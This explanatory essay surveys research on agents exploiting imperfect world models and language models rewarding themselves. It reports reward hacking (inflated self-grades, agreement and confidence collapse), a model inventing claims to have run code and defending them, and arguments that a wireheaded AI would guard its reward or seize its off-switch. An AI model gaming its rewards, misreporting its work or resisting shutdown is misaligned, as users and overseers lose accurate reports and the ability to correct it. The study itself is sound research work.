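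Byrnes therefore prefers the desire-first route, which starts from a dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding. An AI that loved working things out might come to admire people who think clearly and speak frankly, and take pride in doing the same. He explains his own scruples about honesty this way. He says he worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, but is hardly bothered by annoying people when he is confident that he is right. This suggests to him that he cares more about being honest and correct than about pleasing anyone.

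This route would partly answer Dai's objection, because an agent that hates confusion has a reason to check its beliefs against the world. But it wouldn't settle which values are good, and Byrnes is still unsure how the mechanism works. He suspects that it involves some kind of cross-talk in the brain between one's own feelings about a subject and the feelings one attributes to others. If the mechanism depended on mistakenly believing that others share one's enthusiasms, a very intelligent AI would soon notice the mistake. He also grants that nobody starting from scratch would design such a roundabout way to make an AI truthful.

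### What Byrnes claims for AI

Byrnes is writing about a hypothetical AI that learns and plans as the brain does, not about today's language models. He thinks rewarding sympathy alone in such an AI would be dangerous. An AI that wanted only for people to feel pleasure might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. He believes Approval Reward normally restrains this impulse in people by making them proud to respect what others want, which is his main reason for considering something like it for AI.

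He says he has no plan for making such an AI safe, and in the discussion of *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* he says he did not mean to suggest that Approval Reward is definitely a great plan. An AI that only wanted admiration might brainwash people into adoring it. He also doesn't want to copy human social instincts as they are, with their spite and status-seeking. He compares himself to the Wright brothers, who learned a lot from soaring birds but built a plane that didn't look like a bird.

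Researchers have already given simulated agents simpler social motives. *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (2026) took a measure of guilt from published research on people and turned it into a weight in the agents' reward. Setting the weight at this size helped the agents' choices match people's. But weighting guilt is much easier than building an agent that imagines what Hugh would think of its plan.

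Byrnes currently favours an AI that would be a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". It would study the dangers of more powerful AI and tell people what it found, whether or not they liked it. He says that he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but that every other plan he can think of seems even worse.

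## What happens when an AI trains inside its own world model?

Byrnes is writing about a kind of AI that nobody has built yet, but engineers already train some AI systems mostly on events that never happened. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, trace this method to Richard Sutton's Dyna system of 1990, which learned partly from real experience and partly from the predictions of a world model. The usual loop has five steps:

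1. The agent acts in the real environment, and the engineers record what it observed, what it did and what reward followed.
2. They fit a world model to these records, so that it predicts what each action would lead to.
3. The policy practises in the model. It picks an action, the model predicts the result, and the policy picks its next action from there.
4. Training makes actions that led to high imagined reward more likely.
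5. The agent returns to the real environment with its new habits, and the engineers add what happens to the records.

Imagined practice is attractive because real practice is slow and sometimes dangerous. For example, a robot that is still learning to hold cups can drop a thousand of them in its world model overnight without breaking any real ones.

Dreamer, a prominent family of agents that learn this way, judges an imagined action by what follows it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a formula that amounts to

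target = r̂ + γ × [(1 − λ) × V + λ × next target]

Here r̂ is the reward that the model predicts for this step, V is the agent's value estimate for the next state, and the next target is the same calculation one step later. With λ at 0.95, a common setting, the target depends mostly on predicted rewards until the imagined episode ends, and on V for all rewards after that. In DreamerV3, the third version, the imagined episode ends after only 15 steps, according to *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026).

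Training inside a world model doesn't give the agent a reason to prefer imagining to acting. The engineers decide when it practises, and it is rewarded for what it does in an imagined episode, not for having one. Once they deploy it, it keeps only the habits it learned from practising. Those habits may fail in the real environment, because the agent can learn its model's mistakes.

### Fireballs that vanished

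*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an agent that learned such mistakes. The task was a version of the shooting game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average score of 750 counts as solving the game.

"World Models" (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) trained a network on 10,000 games of Doom, played with random moves, to predict what would happen next, including whether the player would die. It then trained a small controller, with only 1,088 adjustable numbers, entirely inside the predicted game. In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that kept the imagined monsters from firing at all in some games. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving a certain way. These moves don't stop monsters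 from firing or make fireballs vanish in the real game.

Two things made the tricks easy to find. The world model had learned only from random play, so its predictions were unreliable wherever a more purposeful player might go. The controller also received the model's internal memory as input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to having access to the game engine's memory.

To address this, the researchers made the imagined game less predictable with a setting called temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into each prediction. They trained agents at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games. The ± figures show how much scores varied from game to game.

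| Temperature | Imagined score | Real score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random moves | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best score on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

At the lowest temperature, the agent survived nearly every imagined game to the end but did no better than random moves in the real game. The imagined monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so it could survive without a trick. Almost any policy scored well, so training had no basis for choosing between them. The language model that graded its own summaries similarly stopped improving once nearly every grade was close to 1.

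More noise brought the fireballs back and made tricks less reliable, because the same movement no longer always led to the same result. At a temperature of 1.15, the imagined game was harder than the real one, and the agent survived longer in the real one. At 1.30, the imagined game was so hard that the agent learned less from it, though its results became more consistent.

An engineer who trusted the imagined scores would have chosen 0.10, which performed worst of the five settings in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber could find the best setting only by testing the agents there.

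### What imagined practice achieves now

Agents have since learned much harder tasks this way. In the video game Minecraft, a player must make a series of tools before mining a diamond, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds from scratch without human examples. It practised in imagination but also kept playing the real game, and every agent in the experiment found diamonds within 100 million steps of actual play.

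Its successor, Dreamer 4, trained without playing the actual game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, gave it 2,541 hours of recorded human play and let it practise only in a world model it learned from those recordings. In 1,000 test games of an hour each, it made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent and found a diamond in 0.7 per cent. A comparison agent that started from Google's Gemma 3 model and only copied the human players made the pickaxe in 11 per cent. Dreamer 4 also did better after imagined practice than after its own copying stage alone, and the practice helped most with the hardest items.

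This required a much better world model than earlier ones. A human player could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall, inside Dreamer 4's model, but only five inside the best earlier model. After the player placed a few blocks, the earlier model would fill in large structures that nobody had built. A policy trained in it could learn that placing a few blocks is enough to build a house.

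Training in a world model has also improved robots' performance on real tasks. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) started with a policy that had learned by copying people and let it practise in a world model that predicts video. On three tasks with one robot arm, such as putting bread in a toaster, its success rate in the real world rose from 51.1 to 80.0 per cent. On three other tasks with a less precise arm, it rose from 15.5 to 28.9 per cent. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reports a rise from 43.4 to 75.1 per cent across four real tasks after training with feedback from a world model.

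Imagined practice can also make better use of limited experience. Jiang and colleagues compared methods on simulated robot tasks, allowing each method 2,500 recorded attempts. Training directly on those attempts raised average success from 40.5 to 44.6 per cent, while using them to build a world model and practising in it raised success to 69.5 per cent.

### World models that predict too much success

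Today's world models still make errors that resemble the missing fireballs, most often by predicting that an action will succeed when it won't. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) tested Cosmos Policy, a robot system that predicts both a video of what will happen and how valuable the outcome will be, on 231 failed attempts. Its value predictions were too optimistic for 71.4 per cent of them, and its videos for 58.0 per cent. A repair reduced these figures to 28.1 and 45.0 per cent. The smaller improvement in the videos matters because some training methods base rewards on the predicted images. Jiang and colleagues, for example, use a small network that computes the probability of success from the imagined scene, and give a reward of 1 if it is at least 50 per cent.

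Bad policies benefit most from this optimism. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared the success rates that world models predicted for various robot policies with their rates in a trusted simulator. For the ordinary models, the relationship was roughly

predicted success = 0.919 × actual success + 0.087

A policy that never succeeds appears to succeed 8.7 per cent of the time, while the estimate for one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time is almost accurate, at 91.4 per cent. The ordinary models often showed a robot completing the task after it had failed to grasp the object.

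In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) blame the training data. Engineers usually train robot world models on human demonstrations, which nearly always succeed, so the models learn little about failure. Yin and colleagues instead let a robot play with objects by itself, sometimes overnight, and collected 30 hours of data that included missed grasps, slips and collisions as well as successes. Training the policy in the resulting model raised its real-world success rate by up to 65 per cent. When the policy trained in a model built from demonstrations, it began to exploit failures that the model didn't recognise, and its real-world success rate fell.

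Hafner and colleagues took a related precaution with Dreamer 4. Half of its training data was clips in which players accomplished something useful. The agent learned from these clips how to act, but the researchers excluded them when training the world model to predict, so that it wouldn't predict success too often.

The clearest evidence that such errors harm real performance comes from *A Case of Mistaken Identity* (2026), which compared policies trained in the same world model before and after a repair. The repair used simulated examples of what different actions would have led to. Each policy made 200 attempts on a real robot, and the operator didn't know which one was running. The success rate was 46.0 per cent with the original model and 76.5 per cent with the repaired one. On a two-step task, it rose from 14 to 62 per cent.

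### How far ahead can an agent safely imagine?

Errors about what happens next can do more harm than errors about reward, because they build up. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the predicted reward is always 0.01 too high. The total error is then

0.01 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.1

Now suppose instead that the model misplaces a cup by another millimetre at every step, and each millimetre adds 0.01 to the error in predicted reward. The total is

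0.01 × (0 + 1 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.81 + 3 × 0.729 + …) = 0.9

This is nine times as much, and it matches a bound that Timor and colleagues derive for both kinds of error. Random reward errors matter less than either kind because they tend to cancel out over many imagined episodes.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that if an agent can adjust its policy by small amounts, a simplified world model that misses some differences between policies must also put some policies in the wrong order. The only exception is a useless model that rates every policy the same. In any other model whose ranking of policies differs from the true one, some small change to some policy will look like an improvement but be a loss in reality. This remains true even if we consider only policies that are close to the best.

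The loss may be tiny, however, and the proof doesn't show that training will find it. The paper therefore also calculates how far ahead an agent can plan before a serious misranking becomes possible. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, and we tolerate misrankings worth up to one step's full reward, its formula simplifies to

safe horizon = 1 + 1/√δ

The horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent, and δ is the largest error in the model's probabilities for what happens next. The safe horizon is 11 steps when δ is 0.01 and 101 steps when δ is 0.0001, so the model must be a hundred times as accurate for the agent to look about nine times as far ahead safely.

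Real agents operate far outside the conditions this guarantee covers. Dreamer 4's discount factor of 0.997 means a horizon of about 333 steps. At that horizon, the guarantee would require the model's probabilities to be accurate to about 0.00001. No video model is likely to be that good, yet Dreamer 4 still benefited from practicing inside its model. Worst-case bounds are often very pessimistic. When Timor and colleagues checked their bound in 525 small test cases, the actual error was typically about a sixty-fifth of the bound.

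### What the remedies cost

Keeping imagined episodes short gives errors less time to build up. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes an agent that imagines only a short way ahead and replans at every step. When it had to swing up a jointed pendulum, its predicted and actual rewards hardly differed. But the agent must then rely on its value estimate for everything after the episode ends, and it can't detect errors in that estimate from the episode itself.

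Jiang and colleagues reduce this problem by starting some episodes in the middle of a task, shortly before the robot usually fails. On two sets of simulated tasks, the average success rate was 82.5 per cent with these starting points and 79.7 per cent without them. But somebody has to identify the critical moment in each task.

A second remedy is to penalise the agent for going where the world model is unreliable. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) lists several methods of this kind, including MOPO, which in effect uses

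adjusted reward = predicted reward − penalty × uncertainty

Suppose a world model predicts a reward of 10 for an unfamiliar plan, with an uncertainty of 4, and a reward of 5 for a familiar one, with an uncertainty of 1. If the agent subtracts 2 for each unit of uncertainty, the unfamiliar plan scores 2 and the familiar one scores 3, so the agent chooses the familiar plan. That's sensible if the 10 comes from an error in the model, but if the prediction is right, the agent misses the larger reward. Hafner and colleagues accept a similar trade-off by keeping Dreamer 4's policy close to the human behaviour it first copied.

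More selective methods try to keep more of the benefit of training in imagination. *HaWMPO* (2026) trains a separate model to detect the parts of an imagined episode that look false, and penalises those parts most. In *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, agents learn to estimate how reliable their own predictions are. In one maze, an agent that acted on these estimates reached the goal at step 190, while an ordinary DreamerV3 agent reached it at step 362.

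These methods need a way to measure uncertainty. Engineers often train several world models and check how much they disagree. This also makes errors harder to exploit, because a trick that works in one model may fail in the others. But using several models takes more computing, and disagreement can't reveal a mistake that they all share. If they all learned from successful demonstrations, they may all predict that a bad grasp will work.

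Only new evidence from the real environment can correct a shared mistake, and it matters which policy collects that evidence. Jiang and colleagues found that imagined success could keep rising while real success lagged behind, because the improving policy did things that were not in the model's data. They then let the improved policy collect 1,000 new attempts and updated the model, which narrowed the gap between imagined and real success. Final success averaged 82.5 per cent, compared with 77.5 per cent when the original policy had collected all 2,500 attempts.

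Ha and Schmidhuber also suggested rewarding an agent for visiting real situations that its model predicts badly. The data it collected there would help correct the model. But real attempts take time, and some are too dangerous, such as having a self-driving car seek out near-misses.

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes asking people to correct the model instead. A person watches two imagined clips and picks the more realistic one. The question has to be about realism, because someone who picked the more successful clip might favour an agent that reached its goal by walking through a wall. In small mazes, 1,600 comparisons, aimed at situations where the models disagreed, raised prediction accuracy from 87.6 to 97.2 per cent. However, a program that knew the true rules made the comparisons, so real people may do worse. A world model trained only on comparisons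 also needed about a million of them to match one trained on 1,000 recorded moves.

### Is this fantasy substitution?

The Doom agent trained at the lowest temperature did badly in the real game because the monsters in its world model didn't fire. Its imagined score was close to the maximum, while its real score was less than a fifth of what a similar agent achieved after training with more noise. Those scores alone meet the test for fantasy substitution, but an accurate world model would have solved the agent's problem. It differs in this way from a student who simply enjoys daydreaming and would continue even with a better forecast.

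Theoretical work points to the same distinction. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that any case of model exploitation can also be described as pursuing a wrong reward in the real environment, but that some wrong rewards do not correspond to any error in a world model. An agent rewarded simply for picturing success has a wrong reward of this latter kind, so better predictions would not fix the problem.

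The Doom agent also could not choose how long it practised in the imagined game, and surviving there added nothing to its score in the real one. If its designers had let it choose between the two games at every step and counted survival in either as reward, an agent that maximised its total reward would have had no reason to return to the real game. It could have collected about 2,086 points per game by staying in the imagined one, but only about 1,092 in the real one even with the best training.

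## What happens when a language model judges its own success?

The Doom agent could exploit its world model to survive longer, but it couldn't set its own score, as a language model that grades its own work can. Africa and Ting trained a Llama model with its own grades as the reward, and it gave nearly full marks to summaries that scored badly on an outside measure. This result alone doesn't show that the reward caused the generous grades, since the model might have graded as generously without it.

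### Grades that count and grades that don't

To separate the two, Africa and Ting trained their models under three conditions. In the first, the model only answered, and its reward was an outside score. In the second, it answered and then graded its answer, but its reward was still the outside score. In the third, its own grade was the reward. The second and third conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them should come from whether the model's grade set its reward.

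Llama and Mistral-7B each worked on three tasks, which were judging whether film reviews were positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. The main measure was

grade inflation = average self-grade − average accuracy

For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the model's own grade was the reward and about 0.55 when training ignored that grade, so more than half of the inflation appeared without any incentive. Some of it may come from mismatched scales, because the outside measure counts word overlap with a reference summary, and a good summary in different words can score well below 1. A model that gives a decent summary 0.75 may just be using a different standard. But this mismatch affects both conditions, so the difference of 0.37 between them is better evidence than either figure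 alone.

Inflation on film reviews was only about 0.20 when the grade was the reward. When training ignored the grade, inflation was close to zero or negative on both the reviews and the sums. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks make manipulation more attractive because honest work earns less reward on them, which fits their dominance lemma. The grading scale could also explain the low inflation, because no grade can exceed 1. A model that classifies 80 per cent of reviews correctly can't inflate its average grade by more than 0.20, even if it gives itself full marks every time. Mistral, which got about 75 per cent of its sums right, could inflate by at most 0.25. Low inflation on easy tasks therefore doesn't show that the models refrained from inflating their grades.

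Africa and Ting also suggest that Mistral may have treated correct sums and high grades as two sources of reward that add up. But when the grade was the reward, a correct sum earned nothing in itself. More likely, Mistral could already add and nothing trained it to stop. Training could still have made its answers worse, because each update adjusted the answer and the grade together. If a model happened to give a bad summary a high grade, training made both the summary and the grade more likely.

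The experiment used two small models, three simple tasks and a very easy way to cheat. Larger models might cheat less, or cheat in subtler ways. Africa and Ting warn that ignoring self-grades during training may not be enough for a model that understands its situation, because its grades could still affect whether people trust or release it.

### A score that only picks the winner

An earlier experiment improved a model's answers by training it on its own judgments of them. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B on human-written examples of answering requests and on examples of grading answers. The model then wrote four answers to each new request and scored each one out of five. They trained it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one, then repeated the process with the improved model.

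After two rounds of this, GPT-4, acting as judge, rated the model's answers above GPT-4 Turbo's 20.44 per cent of the time, up from 9.94 per cent. The model also got better at ranking answers the way people did. It did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that their method mainly helps a model make better use of its existing knowledge.

This model could not benefit from grading itself generously. If it gave all four answers a five, the researchers discarded the set because it had no best or worst answer to learn from. Training reinforced the highest-scoring answer, not the habit of giving high scores. Similarly, a student who grades four of her own practice essays and then copies the style of the best one gains nothing by giving them all an A.

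She can still learn bad habits if she overrates a certain kind of essay. Two rounds may be too few for that to show. The researchers also used another company's model, Claude 2, to help decide when to stop each round.

### Confidence and agreement as rewards

More recent methods drop the written grade and calculate a reward from how the model behaves. One approach rewards confidence. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, which rewards a model for how far its predictions are from treating every possible next word as equally likely. For a vocabulary of N words, the score at each step is

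confidence = −(1/N) × Σ log(N × p)

where p is the probability that the model gives each word. Suppose there are only two words. If the model gives each a probability of 0.5, its confidence is 0. At 0.9 and 0.1 it is about 0.51, and at 0.99 and 0.01 it is about 1.61. The formula doesn't include which word is correct.

Even so, the method worked well at first. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, on 7,500 mathematics problems without showing it the answers. Its accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose from 54.4 to 61.2 per cent, close to the 63.6 per cent it reached when trained with the correct answers. Its score on a programming test rose from 9.3 to 15.3 per cent, while training with the correct mathematics answers slightly lowered that score.

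The other approach rewards agreement. The model answers the same question many times, and each answer that matches the most common one gets a reward of 1. This makes sense if wrong answers tend to differ from one another. A student who works through a problem five times and gets 12, 12, 7, 12 and 30 should probably trust the 12. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, using 32 attempts per problem and three sets of mathematics problems. At its peak, the trained model was about twice as accurate on unseen competition problems as before training. On two of the three sets, it essentially matched the peak of a model trained with the answer key.

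A language model tends to be less confident and less consistent when it lacks the knowledge it needs, so confidence and agreement among its answers often go with being right. These signals can help select good answers from a fixed model. Training on them is riskier because it changes the model and may break their link with correctness.

### When the gains stop

On the third and largest set, with about 17,400 problems, Shafayat and colleagues' model improved for 400 to 600 training steps and then got worse. A model trained on the correct answers kept improving.

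A model's accuracy can collapse even as its reward rises. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained another small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with Intuitor's confidence reward. Between steps 30 and 80, its confidence score rose from 55.03 to 61.54, while its accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 73.43 per cent to zero. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes a similar case with a reward for agreement, in which accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 per cent while the reward rose.

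These runs meet the test for fantasy substitution more clearly than the self-graded summaries did. The model's internal reward rose while its achievement fell from an earlier high on a measure it couldn't influence. As with the summaries, though, "fantasy" is a loose word for this, since the model only became more confident in its words.

Careful tuning delays the collapse. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested five rewards of this kind in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, adjusting the main training settings for each. Nearly all the runs eventually got worse. When they combined everything that had helped, training still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

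The rewards failed in different ways. One multiplied the probabilities of all the words in an answer. Each extra word makes the product smaller, so the model learned to write very short answers. Two others rewarded low average uncertainty, and the model padded its answers with repetition, because a phrase it has just written is easy to predict. Agreement and Intuitor's measure kept working longest. *No Free Lunch* (2025) describes a more gradual change under similar rewards, from underconfidence to overconfidence. At first, models benefit because they stop overanalysing. Then they use fewer and fewer of the transitional words that connect steps of reasoning, and their reasoning becomes shallow.

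A model's earlier training also matters a great deal. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that only models with extra mathematical training made lasting gains from agreement rewards. A general model of similar size improved on science questions at first but collapsed after 500 steps. Confidence rewards led to collapse in every setting they tried. A small Llama model benefited from agreement rewards only after they trained it on worked examples of reasoning. Training it on more mathematical text beforehand increased the benefit but wasn't enough by itself.

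The length of training may explain much of the apparent conflict between this result and Zhao and colleagues' good results using confidence as a reward. Lu and colleagues saw accuracy rise before it fell, so they would have reported a success if they had stopped at step 30.

Lu and colleagues propose a more selective reward. It compares a model's answers at ten levels of confidence, from its surest words to its least sure, and rewards an answer only if it wins at most levels against most of the others. With this reward, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 45.29 per cent on 12 tests at the end of training, up from 39.18 per cent before training. Intuitor averaged 43.46 per cent at its best point. But the run with the selective reward lasted only 115 steps, while He and colleagues' most stable run took about 1,000 steps to collapse. The result therefore shows that the selective reward delays the problem, but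 not that it removes it.

### Why agreement can rise while accuracy falls

Suppose every question has two plausible answers, and a model gives one of them 60 per cent of the time. Training that rewards agreement with the more common answer makes the model give it more often, until it gives it every time. Agreement therefore rises from 60 to 100 per cent, whether or not those answers are right.

If the favourite is right on 70 per cent of questions, the model starts with an accuracy of

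0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54

and ends with 0.70. If the favourite is right on only 30 per cent of questions, accuracy starts at 0.46 and falls to 0.30. Agreement rises by the same amount in both cases.

He and colleagues derive how fast this can happen. If training fully optimised the reward in each round, while a penalty of strength β kept the model close to its previous version, then

new odds of the favourite = old odds × e^(1/β)

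If e^(1/β) is 2, the favourite's share rises from 60 per cent to 75, 86 and then 92 per cent over three rounds. Real updates move the share only part of this distance. He and colleagues also trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, using a related confidence reward, and checked whether its first-choice answer changed. In 22 cases, the model only became surer of the answer it already preferred, right or wrong.

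This explains why gains run out, but not why accuracy falls to zero. In the example, the model still gets 30 per cent of questions right at the end. For accuracy to fall to zero, something has to affect every question at once.

When Shafayat and colleagues read their model's answers after the collapse, they found nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This strategy earns the maximum reward for agreement, because 32 identical answers always agree. A student could likewise make all her attempts agree by writing 12 for every question. The general model that collapsed on science questions in Rahman and colleagues' experiment also converged towards a single output.

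Rewarding a model for matching its own most common answer also becomes less accurate as the model becomes more consistent. Suppose a model gives ten wrong answers to a hard question, and only two match. The vote wrongly rewards those two but correctly gives the other eight nothing. If training makes nine of the ten match, the vote rewards nine wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* reports that at the start of one study, the most common answer was right for only 37 per cent of questions, yet 92 per cent of the individual rewards were correct. In another run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 per cent within about 260 steps while the average reward kept rising.

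### Why wrong votes often do little harm

Training a model on agreement among its own answers does more than sharpen its first choices, because it sometimes changes the most common answer from wrong to right. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, cite an earlier experiment in which this training raised the share of problems where the most common answer was correct from 66.4 to 85.2 per cent.

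Their explanation is that a model learns from many questions at once, and training on each one changes the same network. At ordinary batch sizes, training on a given question accounts for less than 1 per cent of the change in how the model answers it. The rest comes from training on the other questions, so a wrong label on one question has little effect unless wrong labels on others push the model in the same direction.

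Suppose a batch has 100 questions, and the lesson from each question pushes the model with a force of 1. The 70 questions with correct labels push towards better reasoning, for a total of 70. If the other 30 push in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, leaving a combined push of about √30, or 5.5. If they all push the same way, their combined push is 30. Real lessons overlap much less than in this example, so the benefit of correct labels stands out only in batches of more than a few dozen questions.

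Wilson and colleagues measured these pushes in five models and found that, early in training, the pushes from wrong majority votes cancelled out about as well as those from random rewards would. In one batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, and the update still made the model more likely to answer correctly on 82 per cent of them. The researchers could also reverse up to 30 per cent of correct rewards at random without changing the overall direction of learning. When they instead reversed the same share by targeting the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, learning lost that direction.

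This helps explain the two phases of training. Early errors are specific to particular questions and cancel out, but a model that gives the same answer to everything makes an error that all questions share, so each batch reinforces it. This difference may also explain why confidence is a more fragile reward than agreement, since confidence favours the same style of writing on every question. However, Wilson and colleagues report their main measurements of the errors at the start of training and after 10 and 20 steps, long before most of the collapses above, so they did not observe the change between phases.

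He and colleagues also avoided collapse by training on very few problems. Over 600 steps, models trained on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while models trained on 512 or more collapsed. One model improved on two outside mathematics tests even when it was trained on 32 problems chosen because the most common answer was usually wrong. The researchers think that a model can memorise its most common answers to a few problems without changing how it reasons in general.

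### Keeping the right answer in play

Engineers can also pay a model to keep trying different answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how large this incentive must be. In their simplest case, a model chooses among n answers. One leads with probability M, and the rest are equally likely. While the leader has less than half the probability, the model avoids settling on it only if the strength of the incentive exceeds

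n/(n − 1) × M × (1 − M)

With ten answers, the necessary strength is 0.10 when all are equally likely and nearly 0.28 when the most likely answer has a probability close to one half. So acting early, before one answer is clearly the most likely, takes the least strength.

But if the answer a model gives most often is wrong, an incentive that treats all answers alike can't correct it. Hwang and Hwang prove that such an incentive leaves the order of the answers unchanged. When they tried a bonus for rare answers on real mathematics problems, it prevented collapse. With the bonus, the model was more likely to find the right answer at least once in 32 attempts, but less accurate on a single attempt. Someone still has to pick the right answer from the 32, and a vote among the model's answers may pick the wrong one.

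A model's judgement of its own answers can be more useful when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. In a study by He and colleagues, models played Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A solution takes search to find but only a little arithmetic to check. The model wrote a solution, then judged in response to a separate prompt whether it was correct, and that verdict served as the reward. Around step 200 the verdicts became less accurate, as the model seemed to look for solutions that would fool its own checking. Their accuracy then recovered, and the model kept improving at the puzzle. A version already trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60 to more than 80 per cent.

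A model can learn from its own verdict, at least on a task like Countdown. There the model judged the written sum, whereas in Africa and Ting's experiment the grade could rise regardless of the summary. But He and colleagues' smaller untrained model learned with only one of two checking prompts, so whether the method works can depend on how the prompt is worded.

### Thinking about a test instead of running it

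In all these experiments, the model's judgement was its reward during training. A model doing a task outside training may receive no reward, but it can still rely on an imagined result when it could get a real one. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, looked for this in about 4,000 attempts by 19 models to fix real software problems. At any point, a model could open a file, change the code or run a test. The researchers say that a model overthinks when it relies on its own reasoning and fails to seek or use the feedback from such actions.

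They describe three patterns. Some models wrote ever longer plans and carried out little of them. Others, after hitting an error, issued several commands at once, each of which would work only if the one before it had succeeded. Still others predicted that their solution would work, or that the problem was beyond them, and stopped without checking. A student does this when she decides that her method for the third question on acids must be right and never looks at the answer key.

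Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read each record and scored the overthinking from 0 to 10 without knowing whether the attempt had succeeded. Its scores agreed closely with those of four human experts on 20 records. Models designed for long reasoning averaged 3.5, and the others averaged 2.2. Each extra point of overthinking was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower among the reasoning models and about 16 percentage points lower among the others.

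These comparisons don't show that overthinking caused the failures, because smaller models both overthink more and are worse at programming. Comparing several attempts by the same model avoids this problem. OpenAI's o1, set to low reasoning effort, fixed 21.0 per cent of the problems. When the researchers ran it twice on each problem and kept the attempt with the lower overthinking score, it fixed 27.3 per cent. So attempts with higher overthinking scores tended to be worse, though a model may also start overthinking because an attempt is already going badly.

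o1's average overthinking score was slightly lower with high reasoning effort (2.4) than with low effort (2.8). The trouble seems to come from thinking instead of testing, and a model that thinks longer may be better at deciding what to test.

Making it easier to act may help. When o1 could call its tools through a built-in interface instead of writing commands as text, its overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05 and its success rate rose from 29.1 to 47.7 per cent. On a different test of tool use, the same change raised success only from 36 to 41 per cent, so Cuadron and colleagues doubt that the interface explains the whole improvement. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so their success rates are weak evidence of what current models can do.

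### Reporting work that never happened

A model can also report running a test that it never ran. In April 2025, the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. When users questioned these claims, the model often invented details to defend them. This goes further than overthinking because it gives the user false evidence, and a programmer who reads that the tests passed may not run them.

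Overthinking and invented reports are both cases of imagined action replacing real action, but not of an agent rewarding itself. Nobody was training the software agents as they worked, so a model that imagined a successful test gained no reward from it. The overthinking agent is more like one that plans with a faulty world model and never checks it.

Training could still encourage invented reports if the grader reads only what the model says it did. A false claim to have run a test would then get as much reward as a true one, for less work. The model would get its reward by deceiving the grader, like a student who tells her teacher she finished a practice paper she never opened. A student who enjoys imagining that she finished it also learns no chemistry, but her reward comes from her own imagination.

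## How could an AI be given imagined rewards without their replacing results?

A student who enjoys imagining that she has finished a practice paper harms mainly her own marks. An AI that rewarded itself for imagined success might do wider harm. If it only stopped working, its owners could switch it off. *What is wireheading*, an introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that an AI with its reward set to the maximum might stop doing anything, but that a powerful AI might act to prevent interference.

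Experiments on rats give some support to the harmless version. Everitt and colleagues recall that rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre became so addicted to pressing a button that they forgot to eat and sleep. An AI in that state would be easy to stop. A contributor to *AGI and Wireheading*, a discussion on the Numenta forum, suggests that a flood of dopamine interferes with thinking, and that people could simply turn off an AI that worked the same way. But engineers may build AIs that reason equally well however much reward they get, and such an AI could have full reward and still plan to seize its own off-switch.

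### When only survival is left

The reward-seeking agent that Ring and Orseau describe can still plan after it has programmed its delusion box to report a reward of 1 at every step. Since it can't get more reward per step, it can increase its total reward only by continuing for more steps. Ring and Orseau argue that if something in its environment could overwrite its program, the agent would act exactly like one whose only task is to survive.

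A simplified case shows this. A reward-seeking agent knows how its environment works and can use the box to fake its reward while still receiving accurate information about the world. Its program either stays as it is or becomes a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box report only zeros. A survival agent, by comparison, scores 1 at each step if its original program is intact and 0 otherwise. The reward-seeking agent gets 1 in exactly the same circumstances, because it always sets the box to 1 and the simpleton never does. The two agents therefore score each possible future identically and choose the same actions.

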